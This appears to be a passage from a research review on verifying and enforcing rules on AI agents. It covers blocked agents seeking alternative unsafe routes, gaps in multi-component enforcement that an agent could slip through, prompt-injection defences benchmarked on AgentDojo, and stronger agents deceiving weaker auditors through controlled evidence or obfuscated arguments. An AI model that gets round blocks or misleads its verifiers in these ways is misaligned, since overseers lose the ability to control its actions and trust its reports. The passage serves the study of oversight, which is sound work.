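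The verifier caught many violations, but this rarely led to safe successes. After at least one block, GPT-OSS-20B completed 21% of its runs on the simpler tasks and almost none on the complex retail tasks. The planning and checking also multiplied the number of tokens by between 2.0 and 2.8. (The abstract says that the verifier intercepted up to 94% of forbidden actions, while the introduction says that it intervened in up to 94% of runs, which is a different measure.)

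Dantas and colleagues conclude that when agents are blocked, they look for another unsafe route. They suggest that being blocked puts the agent in a situation it rarely met in training, where it is more likely to make mistakes. If an agent's error rate per step is ε, the expected number of errors over T steps is normally proportional to Tε. But if each error leads to more unfamiliar situations, the worst case is proportional to T²ε, so doubling the length of a task could quadruple the errors. None of the studies they reviewed tests this explanation.

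The evidence for the conclusion is weak. If the verifier rejected every attempt in a turn, the system carried out the last one anyway, so a persistent agent could always get past it. Both models were small, with 9 and 20 billion parameters, and may have rarely succeeded safely even without a verifier. Dantas and colleagues give the finding their lowest certainty rating, partly because it comes from a single study.

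Other systems have enforced rules without this problem. Agent-C restricts what a model can write so that it produces a permitted action instead of a forbidden one. It raised GPT-5's compliance with the rules from 83.7% to 100% and its task success rate from 66.1% to 70.6%. Interwhen's checks also raised success on customer-service tasks. Agents may therefore need a permitted way to continue more than they need a stricter verifier.

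But these systems depend on precise rules. Code can check that a refund goes to the original payment method, but nobody knows how to write an equally precise rule against misleading reports. Agent-C also replaces only one action at a time. Dantas and colleagues found no system that could respond to a violation by planning a new, safe sequence of actions.

### Attacks on the whole system

Enforcing a rule takes several components. One translates the written requirement into a formal rule, another checks the agent's actions against it, and another blocks violations. According to Dantas and colleagues, researchers haven't tested such systems by attacking all the components together.

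Suppose the charity's policy forbids contacting patients without consent, but the translated rule mentions only email. The checker could work perfectly in tests that use this rule, and the blocking mechanism could stop every email the checker flags. An agent that texted patients without consent would still get past both. Separate tests of the checker and the blocking mechanism would miss this gap, but someone attacking the complete system might find it.

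Dantas and colleagues compared the safety coverage of seven systems, of which only Meta's LlamaFirewall had results against attackers. On AgentDojo, a benchmark of attacks on tool-using agents, it reduced the attack success rate by 90%, to 1.75%. The result is encouraging for a set of filters, but it doesn't show how well they would work against an attacker who studied them and adapted.

The review may have missed relevant tests. When its authors repeated their search in September 2026, they found 11 eligible studies that weren't in the original 38, ten of which the first search should have found. The attacks on benchmark graders also show that a complete checking system can be tested, at least when the task has a clear measure of success. An attacker targeting the charity's report would need another way to tell whether an attack had worked, such as a false claim planted in advance.

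### When the agent is more capable than its verifiers

Some of these problems get worse if no available verifier is as capable as the agent. A much stronger agent may cite arguments no auditor can follow, or choose among analyses in ways no reviewer would suspect.

Weaker verifiers can sometimes help check the work of stronger ones. In DeepFact, the experts were less accurate than the first challenger, at about 61% compared with 73%, but they reached 80% by auditing its work. Similarly, when a verifier based on GPT-4.1 audited one based on GPT-5, the resulting labels were more accurate than those of either verifier alone. Weaker models have also made graders more robust against stronger models. In mathematics, a small program can check a formal proof no matter how capable the system that wrote it.

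The DeepFact result might not hold against an agent that tries to deceive the auditor. The challengers in the experiment were trying to give correct verdicts and had not been trained to mislead the auditor, who also had two independent opinions to compare. Huang and colleagues found that the quality of an audit depended mostly on the available evidence, not on the auditor's skill, so an agent that controlled the evidence could probably control the verdict. An auditor may also share the agent's blind spots, and a dishonest agent could use an obfuscated argument whose flaw nobody can locate.

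The optimistic reading seems more plausible for claims that the verifier can reduce to something it can check independently, such as a proof, a calculation or a quotation from a source. Much of the charity's report consists of such claims. But the verifier can't do this for the recommendation, which also depends on whether the agent looked for the right studies and weighted each one suitably. A less capable verifier can confirm that the cited studies exist and that the numbers are right, but it may not be able to identify a missing study.
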